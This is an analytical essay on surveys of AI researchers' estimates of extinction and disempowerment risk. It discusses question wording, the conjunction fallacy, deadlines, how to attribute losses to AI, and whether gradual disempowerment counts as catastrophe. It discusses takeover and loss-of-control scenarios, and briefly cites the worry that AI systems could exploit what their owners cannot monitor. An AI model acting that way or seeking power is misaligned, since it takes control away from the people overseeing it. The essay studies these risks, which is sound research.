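AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. AI Impacts often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question to see how much the answers depended on the wording.

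Each respondent saw only one of three versions of the question. One group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will lead to that outcome. The third group answered the same question as the first, but only for the next 100 years.

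| Cause named in the question | Deadline | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| Human inability to control AI | None | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 answers) |

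Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe fits the general wording, which doesn't require that anyone die or that an AI system seek power, and sets no time limit. A respondent would have little reason to exclude a permanent loss of people's ability to secure their basic needs. Relative disempowerment is less clear, because the word "similarly" compares the loss to extinction. Respondents would exclude it if they think a comfortable life without political influence is far better than extinction, but might include it if they think humanity's potential depends on being able to direct its own resources.

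Almost all the respondents also answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues define as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines will exist one day, respondents divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, the same as for the general question about extinction and disempowerment. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of what respondents called extremely bad may therefore have been extinction or comparable disempowerment.

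The means fit this less well. The mean was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2% for extinction and severe disempowerment, which is odd because "extremely bad" should cover at least as much. Perhaps people assign less probability to bad outcomes when they have to divide the same 100% between good and bad ones.

### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

Losing control of AI systems is one way future AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet in 2023 the median estimate for loss of control was twice the median for the general question, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. The spread of the answers implies a standard error of about 1.2 points for the difference in means, so chance differences in who received which question probably don't explain it. The same reversal appeared in 2022, in much smaller groups, but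 it was easy to miss because AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave the two wordings in footnotes.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. People judge a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it, because the detail makes the story easier to imagine. No respondent made the mistake here, because each answered only one version of the question. But the groups' answers suggest that naming a cause brought it to mind and raised the estimate.

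Subtracting the loss-of-control estimate from the estimate for everything AI could do doesn't isolate the structural part of the risk. The remainder should cover everything else, including slow losses, but in 2023 it was 16.2% − 19.4%, or −3.2%, using the means and −5% using the medians. A probability can't be negative, and a bigger sample wouldn't help, because the groups were responding to different prompts.

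A positive remainder wouldn't have measured the structural share either, because it would have included misuse, such as an engineered plague or a war fought with AI weapons that remained under human control. The amount subtracted might also have included a good deal of gradual disempowerment. For example, a company board that can't overrule its AI systems without causing the share price to collapse has, in an ordinary sense, lost control of them. A respondent who thought of such cases would have counted them under "inability to control", and the subtraction would have removed them from the remainder that was meant to capture them.

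Other results from the same survey suggest that a structural share of a few points would be very hard to detect this way. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although the two sound like much the same thing. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put high-level machine intelligence about 17 years away, while those given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when participants saw example odds of other unlikely events.

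Grace and colleagues see these effects as a reason not to take any one answer at face value. They also point out that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting. The survey is still good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, though it is poor evidence about which route to catastrophe they expect.

### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts asked researchers the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen from 16.2% to 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for what appears to be the same survey, which means that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or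 less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

Portfolio also gives a combined mean of 18.2% for three versions of the question, from 1,489 answers, with 51% of researchers putting the risk at 10% or more. The combined mean doesn't show whether people still gave a higher probability to the narrower event. Weighting the three 2023 means by the number of answers gives 16.6%, which is close to the general figure of 16.2% and hides the 19.4% for loss of control alone. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, SMARTmania's Czech report on the same results, presents the versions as a single question with 1,489 answers.

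The sample also has gaps. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. For the 2023 round, Korzekwa and co-authors found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates, but people with strong views on AI risk may still have been more likely to answer.

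A month after this round, Kulveit and colleagues posted the paper that made "gradual disempowerment" a common term. No respondent in any of the four surveys had read it, so it can't have caused the median to double, though Christiano's and Critch's stories had been available for years.

### What respondents had in mind

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the organisers asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. Respondents could therefore include a slow loss of human control in their estimates, and nobody knows how many did.

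Van Erven also worries that such speculation draws attention away from more mundane and urgent harms. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of those harms are early stages of the catastrophe. Respondents who agreed with her would have counted them in their risk estimates, while those who agreed with van Erven would have treated them as a separate subject.

Researchers are concerned about harms of this kind. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality. In the December 2024 round, the first two figures were 83% and 77%, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

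We can't infer from these ratings that most of the 16% or 18% comes from slow, structural causes, because the organisers never asked respondents to connect the ratings to their estimates of extinction and disempowerment. Grace and colleagues also can't tell whether people chose a scenario because it was likely or because it would be terrible. Deepfakes already exist, so a researcher could be certain that they deserve concern without expecting them to disempower humanity permanently.

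Respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent rated only one, "take actions to attain power", below an even chance. Carlsmith's argument depends on that trait. If researchers doubt that AI systems will have it but still see a serious risk, some of that risk may come by another route. This inference is weak, because someone could consistently put the chance of power-seeking systems at 30% and the chance of a resulting catastrophe at 5%.

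People's answers can also differ a lot depending on whether they are prompted. Portfolio mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about other things day to day. But if researchers seldom bring up existential catastrophe themselves, they may also seldom bring up an unfamiliar path to it.

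For the AI Impacts surveys, then, the claim of omission means that respondents overlooked gradual disempowerment. The obvious test would be to name it in the question, which would probably raise the answers, as naming loss of control did. But part of that rise could again come from the conjunction fallacy, so it wouldn't measure how much risk respondents had previously overlooked.

### Dividing a catastrophe among scenarios

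A more useful approach is to have each person divide one total among several causes. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did this in 2021 with a survey sent to 135 researchers, 75 of whom answered. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. In this survey, a catastrophe was "due to AI" if different decisions about AI could have avoided it.

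One scenario was the takeover by a superintelligent system described in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one a slow failure and the other a failure involving influence-seeking systems. The others were a war that AI makes worse and deliberate misuse. The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

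The median total for the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control was 50%, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. These figures can differ because people favoured different scenarios. Someone who gives 60% to one scenario and nothing to the other two lowers two of the medians but still has a high total.

Christiano's slow story is part of that 50%, so the figure covers a slow loss of influence as well as sudden takeovers. Some slow losses may also be counted under "other". Critch's production web wasn't one of the five scenarios, so a respondent who had it in mind could have chosen "other" or treated it as a version of Christiano's slow story. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of these had never appeared in public.

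The results are shares of the total risk of catastrophe, so converting a share into a risk requires a separate estimate of that total. If the slow scenario's share is 15%, its risk is 1.5% when the total is 10% and 7.5% when the total is 50%. Applying the share to one of the AI Impacts figures would mix two groups of people and two definitions of the outcome.

The respondents also disagreed more than the averages suggest. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and his co-authors acknowledged that the scenarios might overlap, which is a particular problem for a slow loss of influence. If people gradually lost influence and the weakened states then stumbled into a war, a respondent would have had to choose one scenario for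 both.

In that survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field. Clarke and his co-authors suggest that respondents may have come to expect another scenario to happen first, rather than finding a sudden takeover less plausible in itself. Either way, by 2021 these researchers were considering much more than one sudden event. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of how they divided up the subject than of what they would say today.

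### What a deadline cuts off

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean estimate was 16.2% when the question had no time limit and 14.4% when it had a limit of 100 years. The median was 5% in both cases. The difference in means is small enough that it could be due to chance, and comparing the groups has the same weakness as the subtraction above. The result is weak evidence that most respondents either expect any catastrophe to happen within a century or don't think much about later ones.

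The time limit mattered far more in a smaller project. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of serious harms over the next 1,000 years, at 30% and 40%.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
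|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Broader set of harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's answer is about 170 times the sceptics' on the 2100 question, but only a third higher on the longer one. The sceptics see a good deal of danger in AI, but mostly after 2100 or in a form that doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, so their answer to the 2100 question alone understates their concern. Because the longer question also covers a wider range of harms, the numbers don't show how much of the change comes from the longer period and how much from the added harms.

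The dates in the last row help a little. The sceptics' median date for displacement is 350 years after the 2100 deadline, so their first answer would not have included any harm that followed from it. The concerned group expected displacement 55 years before the deadline, so a slow loss could happen early enough to be included in their answer.

Displacement isn't necessarily a harm. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to the bad outcomes over a period that extends more than five centuries beyond their own date for displacement, so at least some of them probably thought AI could become the main force shaping the future without things going badly for people. There were only 22 participants, so any of these medians could have moved a long way if two or three people had changed their minds.

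Other surveys set much earlier deadlines. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the chance that, before 2050, advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. This describes an outcome closer to gradual disempowerment than AI Impacts' wording does, because it explicitly mentions control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low, and another group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

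Respondents could read that deadline in different ways. Suppose people pass a point of no return in 2045 but still hold most jobs and offices until 2070. Respondents would include this case if they dated the catastrophe by the point of no return, but not if they dated it by the visible result. That choice could decide their answer when the loss is slow, but it hardly matters for a sudden takeover, where the two dates nearly coincide.

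*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Of the panels, it names structural risks most openly and has the shortest time horizon. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others reasoned and then revise their answers. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation were among the five risks that the experts expected to do the most severe harm in the next five years. The experts judged that if everyone carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

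A catastrophe in this study is a much smaller event than in the surveys above. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would losses of more than $100 billion, a tenth of the damage Carlsmith suggested for one of his premises. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted. This criterion covers some structural erosion, but society could recover from damage on that scale.

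IDM also reports the experts' estimates assuming cost-effective countermeasures. All 24 risks became less likely, but five stayed above 10%, including the structural risks of power centralisation and of inequality and unemployment. The probabilities can't meaningfully be added together, because the risks overlap. Competition between companies, for example, could easily contribute to several of the others. Without countermeasures, the 18 estimates above 10% would add up to over 180%.

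### Questions that count deaths

Some forecasting questions define the outcome in a way that excludes most slow losses. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters in the late spring of 2026 about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The superforecasters' figure that Robins used has the same threshold. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, which IDM also mentions, the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was near 3%.

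It makes sense to ask about deaths because forecasters can understand the threshold without a theory of what human influence is, and anyone can check later whether it was met. Disempowerment can't be counted in the same way. But a forecast about deaths, however precise, doesn't show that the forecasters thought other losses unlikely.

Some polls restrict the outcome, the cause and the date together. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results* notes that people at a conference on global catastrophic risk, around 2008, had estimated only the chance of human extinction by 2100 caused by superintelligent AI. That leaves out catastrophes that happen after 2100, fall short of extinction, or come from less capable systems. The commenter doubted that these exclusions explained the low answers, because researchers at the time didn't seem to put much weight on such outcomes. How much an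 exclusion matters depends on how likely respondents think the excluded outcomes are, which can change as new arguments appear.

| Question | Why a slow loss might not count |
|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, versions without a deadline | The wording covers severe, permanent cases, but respondents may not think of them |
| Grace and colleagues, 100-year version | The same, and the loss may take longer than a century |
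| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | One slow scenario is named; others may be under "other" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe by 2100 | The deadline falls 350 years before the sceptics' date for displacement |
| Svenska Dagbladet | The wording covers it, but the deadline is 2050 |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Structural risks are named, but the period is five years |
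| Forecasting Research Institute, deaths of at least 10% of people | The wording excludes any loss that kills fewer |

Someone who starts from an estimate of the risk of deaths can add an allowance for non-lethal disempowerment without counting those futures twice. Adding the same allowance to AI Impacts' 18.3% risks counting some of them twice, because some of the researchers surveyed may have already included gradual disempowerment in their answers, and nobody asked whether they had.

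## Whether the loss is caused by AI

AI Impacts asked about catastrophes that "future AI advances" would lead to, but left respondents to decide what counts as AI causing a catastrophe. That is easy to judge when a rogue system kills everyone, but much harder when people lose their influence slowly. Critics who say that such a loss isn't specific to AI would leave most or all of it out of an estimate.

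### Losses that may happen anyway

Even in a liberal democracy, a majority of citizens might not be able to make a company switch off one of its data centres, because the law protects the owner. A much larger majority that cared enough could probably persuade legislators to act. But wealth and public office already give some people far more influence than others, and so far this has had little to do with AI.

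In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson argues that AI isn't the fundamental problem behind the fear that it will worsen inequality, or the fear that endless change will take civilisation somewhere nobody wants to be. He says that people have benefited from change so far but may simply have been lucky, and that anyone who doubts the luck will last has a reason to worry about all change. He argues much the same about propaganda. Advertisers and game designers have been able to outwit individuals for decades, and people's protection, if they have any, comes from hearing many competing persuaders.

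Hanson's theory of cultural drift gives a more specific reason to expect trouble without AI. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed him, explains his view that cultures improve when there are many of them and the bad ones die out. The world once had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant elite culture. Rich and peaceful societies rarely die out whatever their norms, while activists and contests for status change those norms quickly. Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign that the norms no longer work. He predicts that population will fall and innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years, and that descendants of insular, high-fertility groups such as the Amish will take centuries to build a new civilisation.

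According to the essay, the claim about innovation is the weakest part of Hanson's argument. Hanson relies on economic models that tie innovation to population, and the economist Charles Jones, whose paper he cites, says his results are not a forecast. Even if Hanson is right, he predicts a terrible few centuries that end with people running a new civilisation. That wouldn't be a permanent loss of human influence, so a forecaster can't use it to argue that a permanent loss in a future with AI would have happened without AI.

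Hanson also expects AI itself to shift influence away from most people. In Quillette he divides the world into AI systems, the owners of those systems and of the hardware, energy and land they need, and everyone else, which today means nearly all of us. As AI becomes more capable, he expects the first two groups to grow wealthier relative to the third. A sudden shift could leave most people unable to earn a living wage. If the shift were slow, AI systems near the important decisions could also exploit whatever their owners couldn't monitor, as human managers sometimes do. People might live comfortably but no longer run civilisation. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, but Hanson is much less troubled by it than they are, so long as the AI systems earn their position under the rules that people already apply to each other.

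### Political choice

On another view, political choices cause the loss and AI is only the instrument. For example, a government decides to automate its tax office and a legislature decides not to share the proceeds with the people who used to work there, when either could have decided otherwise.

Tom Davidson comes close to this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects a few countries and a few AI companies to dominate, with perhaps dozens of people in control of them. He asks why these people, if their AI systems are aligned, would compete so hard or accept so much cultural change that they lose their own power. He accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. But if dozens of people could stop the process, the loss looks more like something they allow than something the technology does to humanity.

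This matters for prevention, since a few dozen people can negotiate with each other in a way that thousands of hammer makers can't. It is a less convincing reason to leave the loss out of an AI risk estimate. If AI lets a ruler govern without human soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, the loss depends on both the ruler's choice and the technology, and a forecaster has no reason to attribute it to only one.

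### Any powerful technology

Hanson has also argued that any sufficiently fast change would raise the same worry. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had warned that people would have nothing to offer machines that could do everything better. In his reply, reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson replaces "machines" with "descendants" and finds that the warning still makes sense. He argues that values have changed faster as economic growth has sped up, so people share more of their lives with younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. On this account it doesn't matter much whether the descendants are biological or artificial.

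The person who reposted the comment objects that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, and nobody would conclude that we should treat it like a child. Anyone who makes the comparison has to show that AI systems resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Another reader adds that past generations disagreed about gods and about whom it was right to kill, whereas an AI system might have the goal of turning the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. That reply applies better to a misaligned superintelligence than to Hammer Bots, which have no such goal. For gradual disempowerment, the more relevant difference is that children grow up to be workers, voters and soldiers, so institutions still depend on people when one generation replaces another.

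A powerful, general technology doesn't necessarily cause the loss, either. Electricity was both, and the economies that adopted it still needed workers. If Tilly is right that states became more inclusive because they needed their citizens, some of the most important technologies of the last two centuries may have strengthened ordinary people's position.

### What AI would have to replace

Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions were imperfect before AI. To explain what is new, they draw on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on worker-replacing technology, which does a worker's job instead of making the worker more productive. Earlier machines, such as power looms and tractors, replaced people at particular tasks. The people they displaced moved, often painfully, to work that machines couldn't do, much of which required thinking. AI may replace human cognition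 in general, and could then also do the new jobs that displaced people would otherwise move into.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that, under plausible conditions, governments could tax the gains and compensate the people who would otherwise lose, even if machines came to dominate human labour. This gives some support to those who blame politics for any loss of income, but it doesn't settle what would be to blame for a loss of influence.

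AI differs from earlier machines in this way only if it does almost all valuable work, including work that nobody has thought of yet. If firms still needed people for even a few essential tasks, those people could become very valuable, and their wages might rise as the rest of the work got cheaper. AI would also have to do the work for less than people can live on. When machines are better at everything, people can still sell their labour, but perhaps only at a wage that doesn't cover food and rent.

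Firms and students would also have to stop investing in human skills, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Past machines often made schooling a better investment, so a lasting fall in the return on education would be a sign that AI is different. And customers couldn't prefer human judges, nurses or musicians too strongly.

People could lose their economic value and still keep their influence, for example by owning the machines or by voting in elections that governments respect. The argument therefore also assumes that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them, which the record of oil-rich states only partly supports. I expect AI to replace some kinds of leverage long before others, so a clean break with the past is less likely than the simplest version of the argument suggests.

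### Three tests of attribution

The strictest test counts a loss only if an AI system directly causes it. If a rogue system releases a virus, the resulting loss counts. The closure of Hammer Co. probably doesn't, because a competitor's prices and the owner's decision come between the bots and the lost jobs. The war that Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagine, in which better submarine tracking frightens a state into striking first, probably doesn't count either. This test excludes nearly all structural risk before a forecaster looks at any evidence.

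A looser test counts the loss if it wouldn't have happened without AI. Hammer Co. passes unless something else, such as cheap imports, would have closed it anyway. This test fits ordinary ideas about causes, but it gives awkward results when another cause would have produced the same loss later. Suppose AI ends human influence in 2080, and other trends would have ended it in 2380. AI isn't necessary for the loss, even though it takes away 300 years of human influence and every chance people would have had in that time to change course.

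The third test compares how likely the loss is with AI and without it. Doctors often can't tell whether a particular smoker would have developed lung cancer anyway, but they can compare the rates in smokers and non-smokers. Forecasters have no such rates for civilisations, so they have to estimate both probabilities by judgment. Still, this test allows for AI being one cause among several, which is how most accounts of gradual disempowerment describe it.

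### Avoidable by handling AI differently

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used a broader standard in their survey, counting any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covers catastrophes that AI causes directly and those that couldn't have happened without it. It also covers a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

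Under this definition, most of the "not specifically AI" objection no longer applies. Bad political choices about AI count, and so do old trends that better choices about AI would have reversed. The trouble is that a lot else counts too. One reader described a world where nobody has built human-level AI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroys civilisation. If an aligned AI would have prevented the war, the definition makes this a catastrophe due to AI, even though no such AI existed. Clarke and his co-authors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. They guessed that most respondents hadn't thought of them.

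Another reader objected that the survey had combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. The researchers saw both as failures that different decisions about AI could have avoided. That is consistent, but the two failures call for opposite responses, so a government can't use the combined figure to decide whether to speed up or slow down AI development.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a permanent loss of human control is 4% without advanced AI and 10% with it. The risk attributable to AI is then 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points, or 60% of the risk in the world with AI. Counting the full 10% as AI risk would include 4 points that would exist anyway, and counting none of it because "this was happening already" would omit the 6 points that AI adds.

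The necessary-condition test can attribute more losses to AI than the net increase does. Suppose there are 100 pairs of worlds, identical except that one world in each pair has advanced AI. People lose control in four of the worlds without AI and ten of the worlds with it. If AI never prevents a loss, four of those ten would have happened anyway, and AI was necessary for the other six. But AI might prevent all four of the losses that would have happened without it and cause ten in worlds where people would otherwise have kept control. It would then be necessary for all ten losses, although the net increase is still six.

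The survey's definition gives a different answer. If handling AI as well as possible would cut the risk to 1%, at least nine of the ten percentage points would be due to AI in the survey's sense. At least three of the four percentage points in the world without AI would also count as due to AI, because people there could have built it well but didn't build it.

AI might also reduce other dangers, for example by helping people to detect a new pathogen early. If the other existential catastrophes don't overlap with loss of control, the sums are simple:

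| | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control | 4% | 10% | +6 points |
| Other existential catastrophes | 5% | 2% | −3 points |
| Total | 9% | 12% | +3 points |

AI still adds six points of risk from loss of control, but only three to the total. If the other risks were 9% without AI and 2% with it, the total would fall from 13% to 12%, and building AI would make existential catastrophe slightly less likely. AI could also increase the risks in the second row, for instance by helping someone engineer the pathogen.

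Hanson thinks AI could reduce the risk from cultural drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he suggests that people who won't let capitalism run much more of human life may let it run the world of AI. Competition would then eliminate AI cultures that don't work, provided that human-level AI arrives before civilisation declines. He worries that laws forcing AI to follow human culture would prevent this. But as one reader replied, the obvious adaptation for a competitive AI culture is to cut people out altogether. The same competition could therefore reduce the risk from cultural drift and increase the risk of gradual disempowerment by AI.

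The 4% is also uncertain because, as Carlsmith remarks in a later essay answering Hanson, "futures without AI" isn't an especially clear-cut category. It could mean that AI stays at its present level or that people build better systems much more slowly. It could even include Hanson's "ems", computer emulations of human brains that owners could copy cheaply. Ems might replace ordinary workers just as thoroughly as AI, so a baseline that includes them could be well above 4%.

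The deadline also affects the baseline. If AI ends human influence by 2080, but other trends would have ended it by 2380 anyway, the whole loss counts as caused by AI in a forecast that stops in 2100, and none of it does in a forecast with no deadline.

### Building AI and choosing a remedy

Someone deciding whether to build advanced AI needs to know how much it would change the total, which is three points in the table, and to weigh that against AI's other effects. The four points of loss of control that exist with or without AI shouldn't affect this decision. A full comparison would also have to add sudden takeovers and misuse to the column with AI.

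Someone deciding which remedy to fund needs to know how much each one would reduce the risk in the world they expect to live in. Suppose advanced AI is coming regardless, and the risk of losing control is 10% with AI and 4% without it. Two programmes cost the same. Limits on automation in government would cut the 10% to 7% and leave the 4% unchanged. Stronger courts and elections would cut the 10% to 6% and the 4% to 2%. Since AI is coming, stronger courts and elections would prevent more risk, four percentage points rather than three. Yet the limits look better when measured by attributable risk, which is the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it. They reduce that difference from six points to three, while stronger courts and elections reduce it only to four.

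A funder can accept everything Hanson says about older causes and still have good reason to act. Carlsmith similarly argues that if human values would drift until the future was worthless to us even without AI, that is a reason to steer the future more. However, he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later generations care about.

Hanson's preferred remedy for mass job loss is a kind of insurance that would pay people from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. It might never pay out if the jobs went slowly, and though it would replace income, it wouldn't give people back their say over what happens next.

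## Whether the outcome is a catastrophe

Suppose Hanson's insurance paid out, and everyone who lost a job to AI lived comfortably for the rest of their life. They would have good healthcare and plenty of free time, but no say in how their society was run. Some people would consider this one of the better outcomes for the century, and would leave it out of an estimate of catastrophic risk even if they were certain AI would cause it.

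### The case for handing over control

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence, and he also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, which he thinks Kulveit and colleagues assume. He says people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do much better on every count. Once such systems exist, he argues, leaving big decisions to people might be like leaving them to a ten-year-old, and refusing to hand them to AI could be a grave mistake.

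The argument depends on why people want control. Someone who hires a good lawyer is more likely to get what she wants in court than someone who represents herself, although the lawyer makes most of the decisions. Davidson similarly thinks that aligned AI could increase people's effective control over their situation. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are ones they would have wanted. Refusing to delegate can also do harm. If human diplomats let a crisis become a war that an aligned system could have prevented, the people who insisted on human diplomats would share responsibility for the deaths.

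Davidson gives a good reason to delegate decisions to AI, but a much weaker one to make the delegation permanent. A client who delegates to a lawyer can still dismiss her. He might reply that a ten-year-old shouldn't be able to overrule her parents, but their authority ends when she grows up, and people who had handed over control for good would never reach that point. His argument also applies only to well-aligned AI, which he says takes more than not trying to kill everyone. Competing firms and governments might hand decisions to whichever systems earn or win the most, and those could be quite different from the systems he has in mind.

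Others think the future could be good even if it didn't serve people, because AI successors might have value of their own. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists several grounds for denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Adding happy people might not make the world better, in which case nothing is lost if they never exist. Our descendants might suffer, or the beings that replaced us might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Thorstad mentions these positions in passing and doesn't defend them. Anyone who accepts the first need only consider what existing people have lost, and if people survive in comfort, may conclude that it isn't much.

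Carlsmith considers it a bad reason for optimism that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to want what is morally right. If someone programs a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, even after it learns what people mean by "good". He leaves open other grounds for optimism, such as the possibility that the systems might be conscious, enjoy their existence or share some human values. But he says people have very little idea how to tell which artificial systems deserve moral concern. A forecaster who counts a world of AI successors as a success is therefore assuming an answer to that unresolved question.

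*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a favourable review of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that succession doesn't have to mean doom. But the reviewer has yet to see a plan for succession that would probably avoid human extinction or preserve much of value, and thinks the chances are worst when people lose control unintentionally. The review gives no numbers for this. It also identifies a gap in the optimistic case, which usually describes carefully designed successors, whereas gradual disempowerment would produce whatever systems happened to win the competition.

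### Losing a future without dying

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe, however, include a permanent and drastic loss of potential even if nobody dies. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a superintelligent AI that creates a nearly worthless future but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, as people have done with giant pandas.

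The loss could be enormous even if everyone lived well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, argues that AI systems with even a slight concern for people would probably look after them. Farm animals suffer because people profit from processes that hurt them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no such reason to hurt them, and keeping them in comfort would take very little of its resources. But the essay also argues that the AI systems would likely keep almost all of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. People would have too little matter and energy to ever grow into minds as powerful as the ones in charge, and in the very distant future they would run short of resources.

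Some readers of the essay doubted that this comfortable outcome would last. One called it a fragile balance, because people would die out if the AI systems cared slightly less and would have real influence if the systems cared slightly more. Another pointed out that enough sunlight for the Earth would be about as small a share of a star-spanning AI's resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, and billionaires don't generally send strangers a couple of dollars. Others answered that people do spend money on saving endangered species. These arguments are about how often disempowerment would be comfortable, and they don't settle whether the comfortable version is a catastrophe. Someone who thinks extra lives add nothing to the world's value may not mind who gets the galaxies.

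The definitions are also more compatible with the optimists' view than people who cite them tend to notice. Under both Bostrom's and Ord's, whether human disempowerment is a catastrophe depends partly on what replaces human rule. Bostrom's definition concerns the potential of intelligent life that originated on Earth, which a flourishing civilisation of AI systems could fulfil. Carlsmith points out that Ord also extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to.

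Whether the outcome is a catastrophe also depends on what "potential" means, which Ord deliberately leaves open. Carlsmith discusses two readings that Ord suggests. On one, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it, and a catastrophe happens when that value falls to a small fraction of what it was. But very good futures stay open in a weak sense even under a totalitarian regime or a society of AI systems, because either could choose to hand power back tomorrow. Carlsmith compares this to the way it is "open" to him to jump out of a window, though he won't. If such futures count as open, almost no form of disempowerment destroys humanity's potential as long as people survive.

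The other reading accounts for how hard each future would be to reach, for example by using the expected value of the future if people followed the best possible policy. Carlsmith considers a looser version, in which a catastrophe is any drastic fall in the future's expected value. This handles the tyrant better, because a one-in-a-million chance of freedom adds almost nothing to an expected value. But mere bad news could then count as a catastrophe, since the expected value of the future might fall drastically if astronomers found that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, although nothing had happened to anyone. The size of the loss would also depend on how well people would have governed themselves, so a forecaster who shares Davidson's low opinion of human decisions would estimate a smaller loss.

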